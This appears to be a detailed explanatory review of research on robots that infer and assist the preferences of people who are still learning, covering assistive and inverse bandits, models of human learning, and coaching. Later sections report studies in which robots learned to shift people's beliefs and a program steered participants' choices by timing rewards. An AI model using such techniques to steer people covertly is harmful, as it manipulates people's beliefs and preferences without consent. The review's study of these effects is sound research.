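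| **Upper credible limit:** favours options that could plausibly be very good, with random errors | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| **Gittins index:** balances learning and earning almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored learning beat no help only when the person followed the upper credible limit rule. The epsilon-greedy learner, like the adventurous person in the canteen, lost the most, nearly 4 points. A robot that assumes this learner already knows what they want will mistake their occasional experiments for slips. The loss with Thompson sampling was very small.

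The exception matters because upper credible limit is the only rule in the table that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour. A robot trained on someone who knows their preferences but sometimes slips learns to filter out random errors, which probably explains why it helped here. If real people resemble this rule more than the others, ignoring their learning may do less damage than the rest of the table suggests. Still, the robot trained on the right rule gained almost twice as much as the one that ignored learning.

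The Gittins index learner lost points even with the right robot, although a robot that always obeyed would have avoided this loss. Hadfield-Menell attributes the loss to the training method, which was too noisy to find the best strategy for helping someone who already learns almost perfectly and is very hard to improve on. The same noise may have limited the other robots, so a robot might be able to achieve larger gains than theirs.

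Win-stay-lose-shift showed the largest gain, even though it is a crude rule that abandons a good option after one disappointment. Its suggestions reveal a great deal about the rewards, which makes a person who follows it easy to help.

The turn-taking and preemptive versions produced similar results. Robots trained on the person's actual learning rule helped epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper credible limit learners, while robots that ignored learning were worse than no robot in almost every case. These comparisons assume that the designer knows the learning rule exactly, and a robot trained on the wrong rule can also do harm.

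### Explore, observe, exploit

The robot's strategy is easy to see in the preemptive version, because the robot must decide in each round whether to pick an option itself or let the person choose. Chan and colleagues found that robots trained on learners went through three phases. They first explored for the person, picking the options about equally often so that the person could estimate each one well. Then they observed, letting the person choose until it was clear which option they favoured. For the remaining rounds they exploited what they had learned by picking that option themselves. A robot trained on someone who already knew the rewards skipped the exploring, because that person had nothing to learn from it.

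In Chan's tea-or-coffee game, the length of the phases depended on the person. For someone who learned from a single cup, the robot picked the first drink, let them make the second, and then took over. When the person made the wrong drink 20% of the time, the robot watched for at least two mornings before relying on their choices. Another simulated person expected to hate both drinks. Whichever they tried first would turn out better than expected, even if it was worth 0, and they would have stuck with it, so the robot made both drinks before letting them choose.

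The robot could also learn not to intervene. In the 15-round game with four options, the robot that Chan trained for a Gittins index learner almost never did.

The last phase depends on rewards that never change. A preemptive robot that had already settled on light pressure would serve the massage customer who took up rowing badly. Once the robot has stopped letting them choose, it cannot notice that they now want something else. A robot for people whose preferences can change would have to go back to observing from time to time.

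### Chan's later review

Chan reviewed the paper seven years after it came out. He still thinks the paper was right that robots should account for people's learning when inferring preferences from their choices. He regards Proposition 4 as the main result but worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting.

In a bandit, nothing the person does today affects what is available or enjoyable tomorrow. With real lunches, though, a curry on Monday may make another one less appealing on Tuesday. The thesis had allowed for a changing world. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan explains that he and his co-authors narrowed the project to bandits after a conference rejected an earlier version, partly because most of its experiments were already on bandits. The narrower setting made theorems easier to prove, but he thinks it also removed most of what made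 the original idea interesting.

The paper also contains no data from people. Chan now thinks it would have been much stronger with fewer theorems and simulations and one simple application to real human choices, even in a toy setting. He adds that it leaves open what a practical algorithm would look like. Training a neural network in simulation avoids the question of how to build learning into a working system, because the designer has to supply a simulated person who already learns in the right way, and nobody has such a simulation of an actual lunch customer.

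According to Chan, no one in AI safety has really built on the work. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Developers turned instead to RLHF, a cruder approach that has no person acting alongside the system and doesn't represent people's uncertainty about what they want.

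## Inferring preferences from a learner's choices

A robot that copies the most frequent suggestion ignores the order of the suggestions, which holds much of the evidence about what a learner wants. Suppose two canteen customers each have curry three times and soup three times in six days. One has three curries in a row and then three soups, while the other alternates. The softmax rule leads to the same inference about both, because it assumes that today's choice doesn't depend on how yesterday's lunch turned out. But the customer who switched once probably enjoyed the curry until a bad one put them off. The one who alternates may have been disappointed every day, unless they just like variety.

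Leaving an option after one try suggests that it went badly, while returning to it later suggests that it was better than whatever the person tried in the meantime. How far a robot can trust these clues depends on how the person learns. For instance, someone who picks at random after every bad lunch might return to an earlier dish by chance.

Chan and colleagues call the task of inferring rewards from a learner's choices the *inverse bandit*. The person chooses while the robot only watches. The robot is given the person's learning rule and tries to estimate the average reward of each option.

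### Decoding win-stay-lose-shift

The easiest learner to decode follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule. With a robot helping, the rule applies to the lunch the person actually ate:

$$h_t = \begin{cases} a_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 1 \\ \text{one of the other options, at random} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 0 \end{cases}$$

The robot can therefore work out whether each lunch was good by comparing what it fetched with what the person suggests the next day.

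| Day | Person suggests | Robot fetches | Next day's suggestion | The lunch was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup | soup | soup | good |
| 2 | soup | curry | curry | good |
| 3 | curry | curry | salad | bad |
| 4 | salad | sandwich | soup | bad |
| 5 | soup | soup | soup | good |

After five days the robot has learned that both soups were good, one of the two curries was good, and the only sandwich was bad. It has learned nothing about salad, although the person asked for it on day 4. That request showed only that the previous day's curry was bad, because the person was equally likely to name any of the other three lunches.

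The person uses only yesterday's lunch to decide, but the robot can remember every lunch. Suppose the menu has only the sandwich, which the person enjoys 45% of the time, and the curry, which they enjoy 70% of the time. A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift alone will keep eating the sandwich on about 35% of days indefinitely, and will enjoy about 0.09 fewer lunches per day on average than if they always ate the curry.

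Chan and colleagues prove in Proposition 5 that, when rewards are either 0 or 1, the same person assisted by a robot can do as well as anyone could. The robot can decode every reward, so it can run any strategy for an ordinary bandit, including the best one.

A robot can find it harder to infer preferences from a more sensible learner. Someone who has enjoyed eight curries out of ten will reasonably order another tomorrow whether or not today's was good, so their order gives the robot no evidence about today's curry. Chan and colleagues describe a contrasting person who suggests one fixed option after every good outcome and another after every bad one, regardless of what those options are. This person would choose terribly alone, but the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last outcome was good, which makes them as easy to help as the person in the table.

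The result depends on the robot being free to ignore the suggestions. In the turn-taking and preemptive versions, the person has to eat whatever they choose, so switching at random can leave them with a worse lunch. The result also depends on rewards having only two values. If the person enjoyed lunches to different degrees, staying or switching would show only whether a lunch was good enough to repeat.

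Chan and colleagues called it surprising that a worse learner could make a better partner, but Chan later described the result as "pretty obvious" in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*.

### How much the choices have to reveal

Chan and colleagues give a condition for which learners a robot can help that is more general than propositions about one rule. It uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If four lunches are equally likely to be the person's best, identifying the best one takes 2 bits, or two yes-or-no answers.

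Suppose that the robot's chance of picking a worse option in round $t$ is at most $f(t)$. By Proposition 6, the person's suggestions up to that round must then contain at least

$$(1 - f(t)) \log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which of the $N$ options is best. With four lunches and at most a 10% chance of error, that is $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$ bits.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information behind it. This minimum is lower than it could be because the proof rounds one term up to a full bit. Without the rounding, the minimum in this example is about 1.4 bits. With only two options, the rounded formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum. Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed.

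Corollary 7 applies the same minimum to the link between what the person has experienced and what they suggest. The robot can learn from suggestions only what the person has learned from the lunches they have eaten. If they have never had the curry, the robot can't infer from their suggestions that they would like it best. So a robot that always fetches whatever looks best so far can't keep regret growing only logarithmically. It has to make sure that the person tries each option often enough.

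The simulations fit the theory fairly well. The robot roughly halved the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret over 50 rounds, to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without a robot. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to their approximate training method.

They also measured how much information five rounds of each learner's suggestions contained about the best option. Learners whose suggestions contained more information tended to have lower regret when a robot helped them (correlation −0.82). Many of the dozen or so learners were variants of epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so this is weaker evidence than a dozen unrelated learners would have given. Within each of these two families, though, the less random variants tended to be easier to help.

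### Five choices and an overconfident robot

In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues tested inference without assistance. A robot watched a simulated person make five choices among four options, then calculated how likely each possible set of rewards was. The researchers scored the robot by the log-density it assigned to the true rewards. Before seeing any choices, the robot considered all rewards between 0 and 1 equally likely, which gives a score of 0, so a negative score means watching the person made its estimate worse.

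| How the person learns | Robot knows the learning rule | Robot assumes the person knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For three of the five learners, the robot that didn't account for learning did worse than if it had not observed the learner at all, because it became confident in the wrong preferences.

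Even when the robot knew which rule the person followed, it didn't always learn much. With Thompson sampling and upper credible limit learners, its score hardly rose above 0, because their first few choices are close to random. For these learners, the main benefit of modelling the learning was that the robot stayed unsure. When the person knew the rewards, the robot learned much more from five choices and scored 1.55.

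A robot can still help a learner whose preferences it estimates badly after five choices. The upper credible limit learner has the worst score in the table, yet over 50 rounds it gained from a robot that ignored learning, presumably because the learner's later suggestions were reliable enough to make up for the early ones. A learner whose preferences are easy to infer, like the Gittins index learner, may have little to gain.

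### Estimating the rewards of rejected options

A learner's early choices contain most of the evidence about the options they gave up, so a robot that trusts only the later choices loses that evidence. Someone who already knows what they like orders the same lunch every day, which reveals their favourite but not how much worse the others are. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, showed that a learner's choices can reveal how much worse the other options are, because a learner gives up on a terrible option sooner than on one that is nearly as good as the best. Stuart Russell had asked in 1998 whether an observer could determine rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

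Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the reward of the best option, but not which option it is. Adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change the learner's choices, so the observer can infer only the differences between rewards from choices alone.

They then prove a limit on how well any method can do. If the learner is expected to try option $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, no method can guarantee an average error in its estimated reward below

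$$\frac{1}{16} \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}},\, 1\right)$$

An observer who sees only the learner's choices can't do better than one who also sees all the rewards, and even that observer would have only $n_i$ noisy outcomes to average. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many outcomes.

This is a problem when the learner is quick, because the number of times a good learner tries each worse option grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Between round 100 and round 10,000 the logarithm doubles, so the robot's minimum error falls by only about 30%. With two options, the best possible error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta / R}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them and $R$ is the learner's regret. To halve the robot's error about the rejected lunch, the person would have to put up with four times as much regret.

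The worst options are the hardest to estimate because the learner stops choosing them soonest. Guo and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four options whose average rewards were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An imprecise estimate of the worst dish hardly matters for choosing tomorrow's lunch, but it could matter on a day when the good dishes have sold out.

To estimate the gaps accurately, the observer has to look at when the learner switched between options. Counting how often the learner tried each option isn't enough, even with unlimited data. The gap determines the number of tries only up to a factor that differs between options, so some error always remains.

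Guo and colleagues built estimators for two well-known algorithms. *Successive elimination* tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls too far behind the best. "Too far" means twice a margin of uncertainty. If the learner plans to play $T$ rounds and has tried each remaining option $n$ times, the margin is

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

The observer can't see the averages, but can count the tries and calculate the margin. When the learner drops an option, that option's average must have just fallen behind by about $2C$, so the observer can use $2C$ as an estimate of the gap. If a learner with 2,000 rounds to play drops an option after 200 tries, the estimated gap is about 0.55.

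*Upper confidence bound* algorithms choose the option whose average plus margin is highest. The observer finds the last time the learner tried a worse option before going back to the favourite. At that point the two totals were almost equal, so the averages differed by about as much as the margins, and the observer can again calculate the margins. Both estimators reach the limit on accuracy, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

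These methods require a learner whose choice of what to try next depends on earlier outcomes. A café customer who tries each breakfast for five mornings and then sticks with the one they liked most reveals only which one that was, since they would have followed the same schedule whatever the breakfasts were like. The observer also has to know the learner's algorithm, including the constants in its margins. Without the constants, the estimates are still correct up to a common scale, which is enough to find that the soup falls twice as far short as the salad.

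People are unlikely to behave like either algorithm. With a gap of 0.25 between the curry and the sandwich, successive elimination would try each nearly a thousand times before dropping the sandwich. Guo and colleagues were partly thinking of automated experiments, where an observer can reasonably know the algorithm, and one of their tests used battery-charging data. They leave the study of learners who choose partly at random, as people do, to future work.

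Later extensions also rely on knowing much about the learner. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) infers rewards from one sequence of choices by a known type of algorithm, in a bandit where rewards depend on features that options share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) moves beyond bandits to tasks where actions change the situation, but assumes the learner improves in small steps of a known size.

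### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

The estimators for both algorithms recover the gap between the learner's own averages for the two options at the time they switched. That gap is close to the true one only because the learner has tried both options many times. When someone gives up on curry after one bad plate, their choice reveals a mistaken opinion of it.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, separately estimate the true reward, which the decision-maker ought to be pursuing, and the sequence of beliefs about that reward that would explain the person's choice at each point. They mainly applied this to matching donated livers to patients in the United States, using records from 1995 to 2020. They estimated how much weight eight features of the patient and organ seemed to carry in each year's decisions.

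Two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, carried little weight in 2000 and much more later in the decade. In 2002, doctors began using a severity score that relies heavily on both. The weights fell as exceptions to the score became more common and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method was given no information about these events, so the match is encouraging. It can't confirm what the doctors believed, and Hüyük and colleagues don't claim to have found anyone's real intentions.

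They could check accuracy only with simulated decision-makers. When the decision-maker learned greedily, their main method estimated the true reward with an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a standard method that assumes no learning. When the decision-maker learned and then partly forgot, which their method didn't allow for, it was barely more accurate than the standard one (0.246 against 0.251).

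In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to infer only the learner's beliefs about rewards. They argue that, without further information, an observer can learn nothing else about rewards from the actions of someone who is still learning. They study learners who choose partly at random, a case Guo and colleagues had left open.

In their model, the person has an estimate $\mu_a$ of each option's reward and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ about it. They choose option $a$ with probability

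$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $v$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher estimate makes a choice more likely. The rule is an approximation to Thompson sampling.

The observer inverts the formula. Suppose the person now chooses the curry 70% of the time and the sandwich 30%, and that $v$ is the standard normal distribution function.

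1. Undo $v$. The value that gives 70% is 0.52, and the value that gives 30% is −0.52.
2. Multiply each value by the uncertainty. This depends on how often the person has tried the option but not on how it went, so the observer can calculate it. After eight curries and three sandwiches, with the settings that Petriconi and colleagues use in their simulations, the uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. The results are 0.17 and −0.26.
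3. Subtract. Both results are too low by the same unknown $\kappa$, which cancels out. The person believes that the curry is better by about 0.44.

The calculation is exact under three assumptions: the person follows this rule, the observer knows the probability of every choice, and the observer knows both how uncertain the person was at the start and how much the rewards vary. Petriconi and colleagues relax the first two, proving that the error stays limited if the person's behaviour is close to the rule, as it is with Thompson sampling, or if the observer's probabilities are slightly wrong.

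The probabilities are hard to estimate in practice, because one lunch order doesn't reveal whether the person had a 70% or a 90% chance of placing it. Petriconi and colleagues' main solution is to study learners who make a batch of choices before updating their beliefs, so that the observer can count how often each option comes up. Their simulated batches contained 500 to 2,000 choices. At one canteen lunch per workday, even the smallest batch would take about two years, and the customer would have to learn nothing in that time. They also tried counting over the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates after every choice, but they offer no guarantee for this method, because the person's beliefs change during the count.

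### Why the method fails once the person settles

Small errors in the probabilities matter little while the person is still undecided, but they matter much more once the person has nearly settled. In the example, mistaking a 70% chance of curry for 70.9% changes the estimated gap by about 0.02. If the person chooses curry 99% of the time, with the same uncertainties, the estimated gap is 1.9. Mistaking that 99% for 99.9%, an error of the same size, raises the estimate to 2.6, which is about thirty times as large a change. This happens because the S-shaped curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so a wide range of beliefs leads to nearly the same behaviour.

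This mistake is also easy to make. A person with a 1% chance of ordering a sandwich at each lunch has more than a one-in-three chance of ordering none in 100 lunches.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore apply the method only in rounds when the person picks something other than their usual favourite and both options had a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. Usable rounds also become rare as the person's preferences settle. One of the paper's error measures divides the total error by the number of all rounds, including those where the method estimated nothing, so it can keep falling after the observer has stopped learning. The average over usable rounds is a better guide, and it levelled off in the simulations.

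All these tests used simulated learners. If the method worked on people, it could expose preferences they would rather keep private, as Petriconi and colleagues point out.

### What they think they like and what they would like

After one bad curry, the canteen customer gives the next one a 1/3 chance of being good and prefers the sandwich, though they would enjoy the curry more often. A robot that inferred these beliefs perfectly would conclude that the customer likes the sandwich better. It could predict tomorrow's order and explain why the customer turned down a curry. But if it used those beliefs to decide what to fetch, it would repeat the customer's mistake and bring the sandwich.

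To choose lunches well, the robot also needs to know how much experience is behind a belief. Someone who started with the same open mind and enjoyed 9 of 28 curries would also give themselves a 1/3 chance of enjoying the next one. But the probability that the curry is really better than the sandwich is about 9% for them, compared with about 30% for the person who has had one bad curry. A robot that fetched all those lunches knows how many curries each person has had, so it can tell that another curry is much more worth trying for the person who has had only one.

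If a person has never tried an option, their choices reveal only their guess about whether they would like it. Chan's example in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* is durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't stand. Someone who has never tasted durian and always refuses it may be right that they would hate it, but the robot can't find out by watching them refuse it again.

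## Modelling how the person learns and planning with the model

To interpret a learner's choices, a robot needs a model of how the person learns. Its designer can assume a learning rule or fit one to records of what people did. The robot can also use either kind of rule to predict how its actions will affect the person's later choices, and plan accordingly.

### Assuming the wrong rule

Chan and colleagues tested how much harm a wrong assumption about the person does by pairing each of the six robots from the 50-round game with every kind of simulated person. Five of the robots had been trained on simulated people who follow learning rules, and one on a simulated person who already knows the rewards.

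An epsilon-greedy learner mostly picks the option with the best average reward so far, and a win-stay-lose-shift learner reacts only to the last outcome. The other three rules (Thompson sampling, upper credible limit and the Gittins index) also account for how uncertain the learner is about each option.

In the table, each row is a kind of person and each column is what the robot's designer assumed. The numbers are points gained or lost compared with having no robot, and bold marks a correct assumption.

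| Person | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | **+2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | **+3.75** | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | **+0.60** | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | **+2.43** | +0.74 | +1.28 |
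| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |
| Knows the rewards | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | **+1.46** |

The epsilon-greedy person gained from the right robot but lost points with every other one, including those trained on a different learning rule.

For the five learners, assuming the wrong learning rule gave a better result than ignoring learning altogether in 16 of the 20 mismatched pairs. But the person was better off than with no robot in only 9 of the 20.

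Epsilon-greedy was the safest guess about how the person learns. The robot trained on that rule helped all four learners who had much room to improve. Averaged over all five learners, it gained about 0.8 points, while the robot that ignored learning lost about 1.3. Chan and colleagues don't explain why it worked so well with other learners. Perhaps an epsilon-greedy person, who both explores too little and makes random choices, gives the robot practice with both problems. The robot trained on the Gittins index harmed every learner except the one using the upper credible limit rule. It had failed even with the Gittins index learner, so poor training may be part of the reason.

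### Correcting for caution

All five rules assume that people judge what they have experienced without bias. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a learner with biases taken from cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model of choice under risk. In this model, losses weigh more heavily than gains, the difference between two large rewards feels smaller than the same difference between two small ones, and unlikely outcomes seem more likely than they are. The simulated learner therefore tended to avoid an option with variable results even when its average reward was higher.

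Their robot has information that the canteen robot lacks. After each round it sees the class of the reward, as if it could tell a bad lunch from a decent or a great one, but not how much each class is worth to the person. It also knows exactly how strong the person's bias is. It looks for values for the classes that would lead someone with that bias to make the choices this person made, then removes the bias from those values and picks the option that looks best.

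Koller and colleagues ran 300 simulations of 300 rounds each, with two options. When the risky option was better, the person earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot, while an unbiased learner earned 100.4. The robot closed only about 12% of the gap, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, the person's caution helped them earn 161.4 alone, more than the unbiased learner's 155.9, but they earned only 159.2 with the robot.

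The model also treats caution as an error. A canteen customer who orders the dependable sandwich may be overestimating the chance of a bad curry, in which case the robot should correct for that. But they may order the same way because they hate having a bad lunch, and then their caution is part of what they want.

### How people learn in bandit games

Chan and colleagues concluded from their table that researchers needed to find out what learning strategies people use. Psychologists have since collected enough data to test which strategies people use in simple games. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, with the rewards drifting over time.

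The researchers compared many hand-written learning rules. The best one keeps a running estimate of each option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. Estimates for options the person hasn't chosen lately fade back to a starting value. The rule also includes some tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for random guessing. A recurrent neural network, which could use the past in any way that helped, predicted 68.3%.

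To find out what the hand-written rule was missing, Eckstein and colleagues kept its running estimates but let a neural network learn how to update them. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 60.8%, so the update formula wasn't the problem. People seem to remember more about the past than a single running estimate for each option can hold. The rules in Chan and colleagues' table also reduce the past to a few numbers, or to just the last outcome for win-stay-lose-shift, so they probably miss some of the same information.

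These networks could help with a problem Chan identified in his own paper, the lack of a realistic simulated person to train the robot on. In an early example, *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next choice that people with depression, people with bipolar disorder and healthy volunteers would make in a game with two options. A designer could train an assistive robot against a network like this instead of an epsilon-greedy formula. But the network would simulate someone collecting points, and people may learn about lunches differently.

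It would also simulate people in general rather than one particular customer. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to individuals and kept them very small, which makes it easier to see how each outcome changes the next choice. The networks predicted choices better than standard rules of similar complexity, but only after training on 500 to 3,000 choices from each subject. The researchers reduced this number by first training a large network on many subjects and using it to train a small one for each individual, after which 350 choices were enough for one mouse. A canteen customer who orders one lunch per workday would take well over a year to make 350 choices.

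A rule that predicts choices well can still misdescribe how someone learns. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fits Q-learning, the standard rule with running estimates, to choices from a simulated person who weighs all evidence correctly. The fitted rule makes this person look biased, as if they learned more from good news about their chosen option than from bad news. This happens because someone who weighs evidence correctly changes their mind less and less as evidence builds up, while the fitted rule uses a constant learning rate. A robot that tried to correct this bias, as Koller and colleagues' robot does with caution, would be correcting a mistake the person never made.

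### Fitting a rule to how people act

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues fitted a rule for how people learn while doing a physical task, such as steering a robot arm with hand gestures. Anca Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the assistive bandit paper.

In their approach, the person has an *internal model*, a set of numbers that describes what they currently believe or want. It might be how strongly they think the arm responds to a gesture, which goal they are heading for, or how much they care about smooth movement. The internal model changes with every observation, in the same way that the position of the arm changes with every command. If $m_t$ is the internal model at time $t$, $x_t$ is the position of the arm and $u_t$ is the person's command, the learning rule $f$ gives the next internal model:

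$$m_{t+1} = f(m_0, x_0, \ldots, x_{t+1}, u_0, \ldots, u_t)$$

The robot never sees $m_t$, but it can infer $m_t$ from what the person does. Suppose someone wants to move the arm 10 cm to a cup and believes that one unit of push moves it 1 cm. They push 10 units, but the arm moves only 4 cm, which leaves 6 cm to go. If they now push 6 units, their belief has not changed. If they push 15, they have learned the arm's true response of 0.4 cm per unit. If they push 10, they now believe the response is 0.6 cm per unit, so they have partly corrected their belief. (The example ignores effort and random error.) From enough sequences like this, the robot can estimate how far people usually shift their beliefs after a surprise.

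Tian and colleagues do this by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the learning rule that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{f,\, m_0} \sum_t \log P(u_t \mid x_t; m_t)$$

The computer takes a candidate rule for how the person learns, works out what the person would have believed at each moment, and calculates how probable their actual commands were given those beliefs. It then adjusts the rule and repeats the process. The probabilities come from the softmax function, so the person is still modelled as noisily optimal, but relative to their current beliefs rather than the truth.

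Each new belief implies a new best way of acting, so in general the computer would have to solve a full planning problem for every moment in every recording, each time it adjusted the rule. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a *linear-quadratic approximation*. They assume that the arm's next position is a weighted sum of its current position and the command, and that the person's costs grow with the square of their distance from the goal and the square of their effort. Problems of this form have a well-known exact solution. The best command is a fixed multiple of the distance from the goal, and the person's random errors follow a bell curve around it. The computer can also use the solution to work out which way to adjust the rule to improve the fit.

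For the learning rule, they used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. It takes the history of positions and commands and outputs the person's current internal model. This doesn't require assuming a particular theory of learning, but the transformer needs a lot of data and works only for the kind of task it was trained on.

The method also simplifies how people act by assuming that they ignore what the robot might do next, and that they act on their current beliefs without trying something just to learn from it. If the same model were applied to lunches, a customer who ordered curry out of curiosity would look like someone who expected to enjoy it. Tian and colleagues also warn that if the person has a bias that the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the transformer will compensate with a distorted estimate of their beliefs, and the robot could then influence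 the person in ways nobody intended.

### Why a robot that plans ahead will influence people

A robot usually plans by predicting how its actions will change the world. Tian and colleagues add the person's internal model to the description of the world, so the robot also predicts how its actions will change what the person believes or wants. In their experiments, the robot arm's movement is always half the person's command and half the robot's, so the robot can affect what the person observes and therefore what they learn.

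In some experiments, teaching was an explicit goal, and the robot lost points for any difference between the person's beliefs and the truth. In others, the robot lost points only for doing the task badly and for departing from the person's commands. It still learned to change people's beliefs, because it had less need to depart from the commands of someone who agreed with it.

Suppose a person has 20 objects to put away and keeps heading for a tray that is already full. The robot loses 1 point each time it gently steers them towards an empty tray, or 20 points in total. Three firm corrections at 4 points each would change the person's mind, after which the robot could leave them alone, having lost only 12 points. A robot that models learning would choose the firm corrections without anyone telling it to persuade, while one that assumes people never change their minds would calculate no advantage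 in them.

Tian and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which a person has to choose among three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. In another task, the person moves the robot arm straight towards a cup, although coming down from above gives a more reliable grip. In both tasks, the robot that planned using a model of the person's learning pushed harder at the start, then needed to help less and did the task better overall. A robot that ignored learning kept opposing the person and eventually followed their commands.

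This is the only part of the study in which a robot changed what people wanted, and the people were simulated. The robot was also assumed to know which goal or way of moving was better. Neither task had much to do with taste, since the person with the full tray was missing a fact and would presumably have been glad to hear it. The simulated people treated the arm's movement as evidence of where it ought to go and updated their goals to match. They couldn't try the options for themselves, as a canteen customer can by tasting the curry. Because half of the arm's movement came from the robot, a robot that was wrong about the trays would have persuaded them just as easily.

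### Teaching people to steer a robot arm

The teaching experiments gave better evidence. In simulation, people learned how a spacecraft or a robot arm responded to their commands. A robot that planned with a fitted learning rule taught them almost as fast as one that knew the true rule, and much faster than they learned alone. It usually stopped intervening once they understood, but it kept intervening with a learner who ignored small surprises, because that learner never quite understood.

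Tian and colleagues then tested the method with real people, who moved a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing at a webcam. The researchers altered the arm's software to bias it in one direction. They fitted the learning rule to 12 people who practised alone, then used it to teach another 10. Each of the 10 tried one altered arm with teaching and a differently biased one without, so that nobody learned the same bias twice. The order was random.

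To teach people, the robot at first made the bias look worse than it was, which pushed their beliefs in the right direction faster. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot was teaching than when they practised alone (F(1, 19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). The measure used the person's own commands, so it didn't include the robot's contribution to the movement.

The participants reported no significant difference in how well they performed or how well they understood the arm. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, in which each attempt lasted about a minute, were too short for people to notice the benefit. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the robot used one average learning rule for everyone. The result is encouraging for teaching people how a machine moves, but it gives no evidence about whether a robot can help real people learn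 what they like.

The closest evidence on steering real people's choices comes from an experiment designed to exploit the participants. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) fitted a recurrent network to the choices of 484 people, who picked between two squares on a screen and sometimes earned a smiley face. The study then trained a program to decide when each square would give a reward. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it still got 157 new people to choose its target square on 70% of trials, where equal rewards might suggest 50%.

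It did this by offering rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and wasting the other square's rewards by offering them when the person was unlikely to choose that square. A canteen cook could do something similar by making as many good sandwiches as good curries, but saving the good sandwiches for days when the customer was almost certain to order curry. The customer would come to think curry was the better dish.

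The experiment shows that a fitted learning rule can be accurate enough to steer real people. It doesn't show that they came to like the target square. The program also controlled the rewards, which the canteen robot can't do. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan note that a program could use the same method to benefit people, and in another of their games they trained the program to make the outcome fair. These results don't settle whether a robot should steer people's preferences at all.

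### Coaching a skill

Help that makes people perform well now can stop them from learning to manage alone. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone-racing coach that takes this into account. The person wants to fly well today, with as much help as they can get, while the coach aims to improve the *value of independence*, the researchers' term for how well the person would fly without its help.

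The coach mixes the person's steering with that of an expert program and decides from moment to moment how much of each to use. To train it, Wang and colleagues simulated learners with a skill level between 0 and 1. Their steering follows the softmax rule, with a higher $\beta$ for more skilled pilots. Their skill can rise after a success or a failure. If help gives them a probability $p$ of succeeding, and a success or failure raises their skill with probability $a_S$ or $a_F$, the chance of improving is

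$$p\,a_S + (1 - p)\,a_F$$

Suppose help raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9. A beginner gains confidence from success but learns little from crashing, so say $a_S$ is 0.3 and $a_F$ is 0.1. Help raises their chance of improving from 20% to 28%. If the two numbers are swapped for a good pilot who mostly learns from mistakes, the same help lowers the chance of improving from 20% to 12%. The coach should therefore help the beginner and let the good pilot make mistakes.

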